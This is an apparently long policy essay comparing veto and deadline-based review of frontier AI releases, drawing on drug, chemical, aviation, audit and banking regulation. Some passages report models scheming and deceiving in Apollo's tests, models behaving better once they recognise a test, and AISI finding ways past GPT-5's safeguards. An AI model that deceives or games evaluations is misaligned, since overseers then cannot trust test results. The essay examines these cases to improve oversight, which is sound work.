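In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of approving projects in organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the first manager and then the second approve it. In a polyarchy, either manager can approve a project alone, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other.

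Suppose two managers each independently approve a project with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p² if both must approve it (screening in series) and 2p − p² if either can approve it alone (screening in parallel). If each manager approves 20% of bad projects and 90% of good ones, screening in series lets through 4% of the bad projects and 81% of the good ones. Screening in parallel lets through 36% and 99%, even though the managers are equally competent in both cases.

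A veto is screening in series, since a model is released only if both the developer and the outside reviewer approve it. An option also works in series when the outside reviewer finishes on time, but when the outside reviewer is late, the developer's own reviewers are the only check. This is not quite screening in parallel, because the outside reviewer cannot release a model that the developer has rejected.

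### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developer's internal reviewers and one outside reviewer each approve 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the outside reviewer finishes on time in 60% of cases, whether or not the model is safe.

Under the option, the internal reviewers wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models. For 40% of those models, the outside reviewer is late and the developer releases the model. For the other 60%, the outside reviewer finishes on time but wrongly approves 20% of them, which is another 12% of the models the internal reviewers approved. The developer therefore releases 52% of the unsafe models its own reviewers approved, or 10.4% of all unsafe models. The same steps give the other figures.

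| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models released on time | Safe models released late | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review alone | 20% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Option | 10.4% | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Veto | 4% | 48.6% | 32.4% | 19% |

The choice between the veto and the option depends on how many models are unsafe and how bad each mistake is. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and wrongly refusing a safe model is ten times as bad as releasing it late. The veto lets through 2 unsafe models and the option 5.2, so the veto prevents 3.2 unsafe releases. But it also wrongly refuses about 34 more safe models and delays about 308 more, which together are as bad as about 650 delays. The veto is therefore better if an unsafe release is more than about 203 times as bad as a delay.

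If a delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million, the break-even is about $2 billion per unsafe release. That is an average over all unsafe releases, many of which might do no harm. If one in ten led to a disaster, each disaster would have to cost about $20 billion to reach that average. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would easily exceed that, but a series of minor cyberattacks probably would not.

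### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. Costs are still in units of the original delay.

| Change | The veto is better if an unsafe release costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 203 delays |
| 1% of models are unsafe | 1,058 |
| 20% of models are unsafe | 43 |
| Wrongly refusing a safe model costs 50 delays | 631 |
| Each late release costs three times as much | 395 |
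| Internal reviewers approve 50% of unsafe models | 81 |
| The outside reviewer approves 60% of unsafe models | 406 |
| The outside reviewer is on time in 30% or 90% of cases | 203 |

In the last row, the break-even stays the same however often the outside reviewer is late, because the two rules give different results only when the reviewer is late. If the reviewer is late twice as often, the veto prevents twice as many unsafe releases but also causes twice as many delays and wrongful refusals. The length of the delays does matter, though. People often argue that a slow agency should not have a veto, and the reason is that an agency that is often late probably has a backlog, so each developer may wait for months.

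The share of unsafe models matters most, and nobody knows what it is. Someone who thinks one frontier model in five is too dangerous to release may prefer a veto even if they expect less harm from an unsafe release than someone who thinks the share is one in a hundred would need to expect. The two could agree about everything else, including the agency's competence, and still want different laws. The share may also rise as models become more capable, so an option could be the right rule now but the wrong one in a few years.

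A weak internal review strengthens the case for a veto, because more unsafe models reach the second check. If the law treats all developers alike, a company with excellent reviewers would bear much of the veto's burden, even though the public needs the veto mainly because of less careful rivals.

Adding vetoes soon stops being worthwhile. A third independent reviewer with the same accuracy would cut the share of unsafe models released from 4% to 0.8%, but also the share of safe models released from 81% to 72.9%. If two outside reviewers each independently finished on time in 60% of cases, both would be on time in 36%. The developer of GPT-5.6 Sol faced a similar problem when the Commerce Secretary warned it to get sign-off from more agencies.

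*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also analyses how many members a committee should have and how many of them should have to agree. In the worked example, a rule that needs two approvals from three reviewers would release 10.4% of unsafe models, the same share as the option, but 97.2% of safe ones. These figures assume that all three reviewers finish on time and that their mistakes are independent. The rule also requires three full reviews, and two reviewers could outvote a third who had found a real danger.

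### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Assuming that reviewers make independent mistakes overstates the benefit of adding a second reviewer. An outside reviewer often reads the developer's test results and risk report, and if those leave out a danger, both reviewers may miss it.

Suppose the outside reviewer reaches the same answer as the internal reviewers half the time, because it relies on their evidence, and judges independently otherwise. It would then approve 60% of the unsafe models that internal review had approved, instead of 20%. Under the veto, 12% of unsafe models would be released, three times as many as before, and under the option, 15.2% would be. The break-even would rise from 203 delays to about 310. If the outside reviewer always copied the internal reviewers, the veto would stop no additional unsafe models but would still delay releases.

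If the outside reviewer were wrong about the same models as the developer, this would be hard to detect from the reviewer's record. Tested on a full set of models, the reviewer would still approve 20% of the unsafe ones and 90% of the safe ones.

An outside reviewer should do at least some tests of its own. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it can look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Results from Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, provide some evidence that a second set of tests finds new problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British institute found. Neither lists any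 found by CAISI, although CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish.

A developer and an outside reviewer can make the same mistake even when they test a model separately. If the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, both may judge it safer than it is.

### When internal reviewers expect a backstop

The worked example also assumes that internal reviewers are equally careful with or without an outside check. But if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, they may spend less time on a difficult model or approve it despite their doubts. Sah and Stiglitz recognised that the way an organisation arranges its decisions can change the errors its members make, as well as how those errors combine.

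Suppose the internal reviewers become less strict and approve 40% of unsafe models instead of 20%. The option would then release 20.8% of unsafe models, slightly more than the 20% that strict internal review would release alone. The veto would release 8%, twice as many as before but still far fewer than 20%.

Internal reviewers seem more likely to slacken under a veto, because they know the outside reviewer will always have to decide. Under an option they cannot count on a finished review, so a careful company has more reason to keep its own standards high, though a careless one may treat a missed deadline as permission to release. This concern is based on incentives, not on findings about AI companies, but it would be easy to guard against. The internal reviewers could record their decision and reasons before they see the outside result, and the company could report how often the outside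 reviewer rejected a model they had approved. If that rate rose, the board would have reason to look for slackening.

### What happened when silence stopped meaning permission

US chemicals law has used both defaults. From the late 1970s until 2016, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before starting production. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days, restrict the chemical or ask for more information. If it did nothing, the company could start.

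The law did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA, and most did not. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA estimated only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA often had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. It could demand tests only if it already had some evidence of risk, which was hard to get without tests.

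In June 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA must now make a finding about the risk of each new chemical before the company can begin production. If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. The GAO reported in 2023 that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, and blamed gaps in workforce planning for some of the missed deadlines.

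The default may not have caused all the delay in this before-and-after comparison, because Congress changed the standard of review and the EPA's workload at the same time. The figures also don't measure how many people the new rule protected. But they show that a duty to decide does not produce timely decisions if the agency lacks staff, and that refunding a fee is a weak incentive. If Congress gave CAISI a veto without first building up its staff, a backlog would be likely.

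Even if the review period starts only once the reviewer has access to the model, a developer could supply very little test data and wait for the deadline. The law should also require that the reviewer have a complete set of specified test results before the period starts.

### Two rules for the same drug

The FDA uses both defaults, at different stages of a drug's development. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company must wait for the FDA's approval.

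In a one-year sample of about 1,400 applications to begin trials, the FDA put roughly 9% on hold. FDA staff also studied 302 applications to market new drugs, first submitted between 2000 and 2012, and found that the agency approved half of them in the first round and nearly three-quarters in the end. Drugs that it rejected at first and approved later took a median of 435 more days. The difference between the trial and marketing figures does not measure the effect of the default, because the FDA applies a much harder test before it lets a company sell a drug. But the marketing figures show how a veto can become a long delay while the company gathers more evidence.

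The reason for using two rules for drugs applies fairly well to AI. A drug trial exposes a limited number of consenting people under medical supervision, and the FDA can stop it. Once the drug is on sale, it may reach millions. Similarly, a developer that releases a hosted model to a few hundred vetted customers can monitor them closely and cut them off. This supports an option for limited release and a veto for general release, at least for the most dangerous models.

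The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the people most at risk from a limited release may not have agreed to the risk, as people taking a drug in a trial have. They may be the targets of an attack by a customer or by someone who has stolen a customer's access.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline may also make a review worse. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later reduced to 10, for other drugs. A company still could not sell its drug if the FDA missed the deadline, but the agency risked losing fee money.

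*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines how review deadlines affected the FDA's decisions. It uses data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

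Carpenter and colleagues then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The analysis adjusted for the disease each drug treated, how many earlier drugs treated it, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. They suspected that the FDA had cut short its final discussions about labels and managing risks.

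FDA economists disputed the link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems. An earlier version of the study, published in March 2008, had already needed correction after the agency pointed out mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result a lot.

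Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 analysis as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the analysis had data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that does not make the criticism wrong. There is strong evidence that the FDA hurried to meet its deadlines, but whether this made drugs less safe is unsettled.

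Deadlines would probably rush AI reviews too, since an agency with one month to review a model would be under more pressure than an agency with ten. The effect on safety would depend on whether the reviewer holds a veto or an option. Suppose that in the worked example a deadline makes the outside reviewer finish every review on time but approve 40% of unsafe models instead of 20%. Under a veto, unsafe releases would double from 4% to 8%. Under an option, they would fall from 10.4% to 8%, because a hurried review catches more unsafe models than an unfinished one. The deadline would reduce unsafe releases under an option as long as the hurried reviewer missed fewer than 52% of unsafe models.

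### CAISI's capacity

CAISI has very little money for either role. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for the 2026 fiscal year and the two before it, so the $15 million that Sexton estimated in work for Third Way was probably too high. In July, Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

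CAISI had finished more than 40 assessments by May 2026. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many more it has finished, how long each assessment took or how often it would have met a deadline. CAISI has also lacked a permanent director since the last one resigned, though the head of its parent institute is filling in.

CAISI's whole budget would come to about $590,000 per model if divided among about 17 major models a year, but the agency also has to develop standards and conduct research. The FDA was due to spend $680 million on reviewing new drugs in 2008, about half of it from company fees.

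A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at the July hearing covered by FedScoop that the agency would eventually need closer to $100 million. That larger budget would come to about $5.9 million per model. Turning the money into finished reviews would take time, though. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the main limits to be specialist staff, whom AI companies can pay far more, and secure computers for classified work. Computing power for the tests is a smaller problem, because running a model costs much less than training one.

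Congress could make the developers pay. Five companies could cover $100 million by paying $20 million each, a small sum for companies that spend billions on AI. The FDA's drug-review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of fees from drug companies. But the FDA risked losing fee money if it missed its deadlines, and that pressure worried Carpenter and colleagues. CAISI should be able to keep its fees when a review takes longer than planned.

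### What to do when a review is late

Congress could choose a time-limited extension as a middle option between an automatic release and an indefinite wait. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests replacing the automatic release in OpenAI's blueprint with such an extension, like the 30-day one in the American AI Security Act.

Another possibility is a limited release while the review continues. The trusted defenders to whom Sexton would give access first could start using the model on the planned date, and everyone else would wait for the outside reviewer's decision.

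To compare these rules, the worked example needs a few more invented inputs. Suppose 60% of outside reviews finish on time, 30% finish during one extension and 10% take much longer. A release during or at the end of the extension counts as one delay, and waiting for a very long review counts as five. A limited release avoids half the loss from waiting. If the model is unsafe and the reviewer later refuses it, the limited release does 10% of the harm of a general release.

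| If the outside review is late | Unsafe models that reach the public | Safe models that reach the public | Cheapest rule if an unsafe general release costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the deadline | 10.4% | 84.6% | Less than about 226 delays |
| One extension, then release | 5.6% | 81.9% | Never |
| Limited release until the review ends | 4% | 81% | About 226 to 962 delays |
| No release until the review ends | 4% | 81% | More than about 962 delays |

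Limited release does well here because it keeps most of the protection of a veto and makes waiting less harmful. However, the second column leaves out another 6.4% of unsafe models, which reach the selected customers before the reviewer refuses them. If those customers could do half the harm of a general release instead of a tenth, limited release would never be the best rule, however bad an unsafe release was compared with a delay. One extension would then be best if an unsafe release was between about 239 and 481 times as bad as a delay. The choice between limited release and one extension therefore depends on how well the developer can vet and monitor its first customers.

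An extension helps only if the reviewer finishes the review during it. If most late reviews were still unfinished 30 days later, the extension would delay safe models and stop few unsafe ones. Congress could allow an extension only when the reviewer explains in writing which tests remain and why they matter. That would also discourage an agency from treating the longer period as its normal deadline.

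A limited release needs its own deadline, because an agency that has already given the most important customers access may feel little pressure to finish its review. Congress can put pressure on the agency without allowing the model's release. *Agency Delay*, a Congressional Research Service report on slow rulemaking, explains that Congress can set hard deadlines and penalise an agency that misses them. People harmed by the delay can sue, but only if the law requires the agency to act. If Congress took this approach for AI, it should require the agency to decide on each model, so that a developer could ask a court to order a decision either way by a certain date.

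Releasing a model to selected customers during the review helps little if the developer plans to publish the weights, because a customer who received them could leak them and make the release public and permanent. The developer could offer a few customers a hosted version while it waits, but it should keep the weights private until the reviewer has finished.

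## Whether an outside reviewer can see enough and refuse

Giving a late reviewer more time helps only if the reviewer can find a danger and is willing to report it. The reviewer needs access, time and skill to find the danger, and independence to report it, because the developer will often want a different answer.

In the invented case, the result depends on the evaluator's access, time, expertise and independence. The evaluator found 8 failures in 100 attempts, but it might have found only 3 if it could only send the model single questions. With only two days, it might have made just 30 attempts. It should then expect one or two failures if the true rate was 5% and two or three if it was 8%, a difference too small to reliably tell the two rates apart. Without cybersecurity specialists, it could not have judged which answers would help an attacker. And an evaluator that wanted the developer's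 business next year might have classed three of the eight answers as harmless and reported 5 failures, which is within the limit.

A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

Evaluators of frontier AI are asking for less than this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. A developer could meet these conditions and still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and hire a more lenient one the next year. An experiment in India suggests that this control over the evaluator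 matters a great deal.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 473 factories to either keep this system or switch to a new one.

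Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. In what the experimenters called back-checks, a separate team repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors reported suspiciously many factories just below the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

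Pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly at the most polluting factories. An honest report put these factories at the greatest risk, because the regulator tended to punish extreme violations and could close a factory. An honest AI audit would probably have less effect if nobody could act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Deciding whether a model's answer would help an attacker also leaves an auditor more room for judgement than measuring dust from a chimney. This makes an AI evaluation harder to repeat, and makes it easier for an evaluator to be lenient without being caught.

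### What the AI proposals copy

Most proposals for AI audits copy one part of the Gujarat treatment. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body backed by the US government. Developers would fund it, much as the financial industry funds the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, and passing the body's tests could later become compulsory.

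Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products.

| Proposal | Part of the Gujarat treatment it copies |
|---|---|
| White House accord | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | None, though it rules out payment that depends on the findings |
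| Anthropic's framework | Random assignment, as an option for lawmakers |
| Contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Central payment |
| Hassabis's standards body | Central payment; developers also could not shop around, because one body would review every model |
| FRONTIER Act | A reward for accuracy, loosely: evaluators can lose their licences for missing inadequate safeguards |
| Government auditors, as senators discussed | Back-checks, if the auditors repeated private evaluators' tests |

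Back-checks are the most neglected part of these proposals, though they would be fairly easy to add. CAISI could repeat a random fifth of private evaluations, which would be three or four a year with about 17 major models. An evaluator that had been lenient about three models would then face a roughly even chance of CAISI rechecking at least one of them. That is a weaker deterrent than in Gujarat, where auditors took many more readings, so the penalty for a false report would have to be larger.

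Random assignment may also be less effective for AI because there are so few evaluators. If three organisations review every developer, each will repeatedly review the same ones, and its staff may hope to work for one of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a waiting period before staff can join a developer, which would help with the problem of staff seeking jobs there.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

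The FAA certifies American aircraft designs, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees itself, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. They represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX under this system. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before both crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

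The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

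Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although some of the agency's flight-test staff did. The FAA had access to Boeing in principle, but the people deciding on safety lacked the facts they needed.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who checked the aircraft, 39% of respondents said they had sometimes perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

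Besides the failures of delegation, the House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on some safety questions. A government reviewer can therefore give way to a company even when the company neither hires nor pays the reviewer.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects to represent the agency, and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate certain findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

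Congress kept delegation, partly for practical reasons. In 2019 the FAA's acting head had told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

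The panel found that the remaining weakness was in pay and dismissal, which the 2020 law had dealt with less thoroughly than appointment. Congress could make the same mistake with AI if it licensed private evaluators but let developers decide whether to renew the evaluators' contracts.

### Bank examiners and Credit Suisse

Bank examiners have more independence than Boeing's representatives did. In the United States, they work for the government or a Federal Reserve bank. Each of the largest banks has a team that examines it all year, often from offices on site. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, and a senior examiner who leaves must wait a year before working for that bank.

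Their agencies can also respond in steps. An examiner who finds a problem might first give management a deadline to fix it. If that fails, the agency can issue a formal order, impose fines or remove executives, and in the worst cases the authorities can close the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate, presumably as a figure of speech, that supervisors use the milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. The milder powers work partly because the bank knows the stronger ones could follow.

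Even compulsory fees can leave a reviewer financially dependent on the companies it reviews. Some American banking agencies are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, and a bank can sometimes switch agencies by changing its type of charter. Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest bank to fail in US history, had provided 12 to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency's examiners had found serious problems at the bank for years, but the agency was slow to make the bank fix them. Congress later abolished the agency.

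A pooled fund for AI evaluators could depend even more on each contributor, because there are so few developers. Under the term sheet from Rosenbacke and colleagues, one company could provide up to 20% of the money. Payments therefore need to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, so that a company cannot threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

Credit Suisse's regulator, FINMA, never used its strongest power, even though it knew a lot about the bank's problems. From 2018 to 2022, it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It also completed several enforcement cases before a weekend takeover rescued the bank in March 2023.

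FINMA's reluctance is understandable. Withdrawing a large bank's licence might have started the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA also lacked some intermediate powers, and afterwards it asked for the right to impose fines and for rules holding individual senior managers responsible.

Stopping one AI model's release is far less drastic than closing a bank, since the developer can keep selling its older models. Officials should therefore find it easier to do, but probably still not easy. This is another reason to allow narrower restrictions, as the FRONTIER Act does.

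### What evaluators saw before particular releases

In 2025, outside evaluators of frontier models usually had a few weeks to test a model. METR received GPT-5 about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about things METR could not test, such as how the model had been trained. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the threats it examined, but that conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's answers being true.

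METR does not accept payment from developers for evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. This protects it from pressure to please a paying client, but it still depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers could not tell whether those staff had removed anything important.

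Britain's AI Security Institute has the advantage of public funding. In 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, details of how they worked and versions of the models without some of the safeguards. This access let the institute look for the weakest point, which an ordinary user would have had to guess. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, including ways to get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI fixed or otherwise responded to many of these.

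This is good evidence that outside testing can change a product, but much weaker evidence that an evaluator can stop a release, because the institute is not a regulator and OpenAI could decide which fixes were good enough.

Apollo Research came closer to a refusal. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its safety document and said it had found related problems itself and largely fixed them in the version it released that May. The advice may have helped, but Anthropic's own tests might have led to the same changes.

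Apollo also had little time. Anthropic gave it a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the public release. The model's outputs referred so often to the possibility of being in a test that Apollo doubted its results would mean much. Apollo decided it needed substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule, but would have had to wait if Apollo had held a veto.

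These cases all come from documents the developer or the evaluator chose to publish, so an evaluation that ended in a private dispute could easily be missing. There seems to be no public case in which a developer cancelled a launch because an outsider objected. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but because of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which would give outsiders a better measure than the number of evaluations completed.

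### Access inside the company

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. GovAI recommends that evaluators work inside the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would start by examining how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well its models are aligned.

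The companies have promised embedded evaluators to address this problem, but the access varies. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reported criticism of the terms OpenAI offered its four assessors in November. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

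If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts assessors at Apollo, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a release would probably hesitate to speak to an assessor on those terms. At Boeing, the missing fact was a pilot's result in a simulator. An outsider would have been more likely to learn it from one of the pilot's colleagues than from a test of the finished aircraft.

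OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use an established process to get a statement from the company about things they have learned informally. Some limits are reasonable because a company has to protect trade secrets and its employees' privacy, but it should not be able to choose everyone the assessors hear from. Assessors could have a confidential line open to any employee, while the company keeps control over a narrow list of technical secrets.

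Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before OpenAI announced the agreements, warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

A law could make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Before a developer could release a covered model, independent auditors would have to verify that the developer met federal safeguards. The framework is a set of aims, so it doesn't specify how long auditors would have or who would choose them.

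### Levels of audit assurance

When a developer says that outsiders have audited its model, the audit could have been anything from a week of questions to months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At the first and lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited period. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper suggests the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

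The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A thorough audit could conclude that a model is dangerous, so developers should not use a high level to market a model as safe. But a sign-off rule could require a minimum level. METR's four-week evaluation of GPT-5 would probably rank near the bottom, because METR had to take OpenAI's word on several important points.

The Associated Press reports that Miles Brundage, the paper's corresponding author, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. He therefore has an interest in the idea succeeding. The scale is still useful to people who oppose compulsory audits, because they too need to know how much work went into a voluntary one.

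### Federal examiners inside developers

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would replace the private evaluator with a federal one. It names no author or organisation, so readers cannot judge whose interests it serves. Dedicated teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and review safeguards while the models are being built. They would have full access to facilities and models, but would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

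The examiners would check each model against a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. Like biosafety levels for laboratories, it would require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Six months is optimistic for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to measure it yet. The deadline may be feasible for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where developers already have thresholds that officials could adapt.

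The proposal is modeled on the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants, and also cites the Pentagon staff who oversee work inside contractors' factories. It would solve much of the problem with appointment and pay, since a developer would not choose its examiners or set their salaries. Examiners who arrived while a model was being trained would also have months to learn about it, instead of 12 days.

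But the proposal does not expressly let examiners stop a release. They would "identify and address" risks, which could mean anything from a conversation to an order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can order a reactor to shut down based on what its inspectors find. The AI examiners could get similar backing if they reported to an official with a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. That official would then have much better evidence before a launch.

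Finding the examiners would be difficult. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. But the agency would need only a small number of examiners. Five teams, each twice the size of METR's at Anthropic, would total 60 people. Congress could let the agency pay them well above the usual government scale.

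Federal examiners would also be easier for politicians to dismiss. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of his appointment in 2026. He adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about cyberattacks. An examiner who saw that might hesitate to object to a model the White House wanted released, or to clear one it wanted stopped. Fixed terms would give examiners some protection, as would requiring officials to record their reasons whenever they overruled one.

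## How company authority differs from government authority

A company can refuse to sell access to a model because it owns the model, while a government agency needs a legal power to keep it off the market. A federal examiner could stop a release only with such a power, which no private auditor has and which politicians could misuse.

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Ownership of the model and contracts with customers | Constitution and statute |
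| Duties | Mainly to owners and customers, and to others as the law requires | To the public, within legal limits |
| Reach | Its own models | Every developer the law covers, though an order may name only one |
| Information | Training records, internal tests, its own staff | Intelligence about attackers, and tests of several companies' models |
| Sanctions | Refusing or ending access, suing over a broken contract | Fines, bans and sometimes prison |
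| Secrecy | Trade secrets | Classified information |
| Appeal | Complaining, buying from a rival, sometimes suing | Courts, as far as the law allows |
| Territory | Anywhere it offers the model | Its own territory, and the foreign dealings of companies based there |

The most important difference is reach, since a company's decision binds only that company. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, no other company had to withhold a model. A company can also reverse its own decision. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class model too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations, but it released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It had added safeguards by then, so the reversal may have been sensible, but legally the decision was Anthropic's alone.

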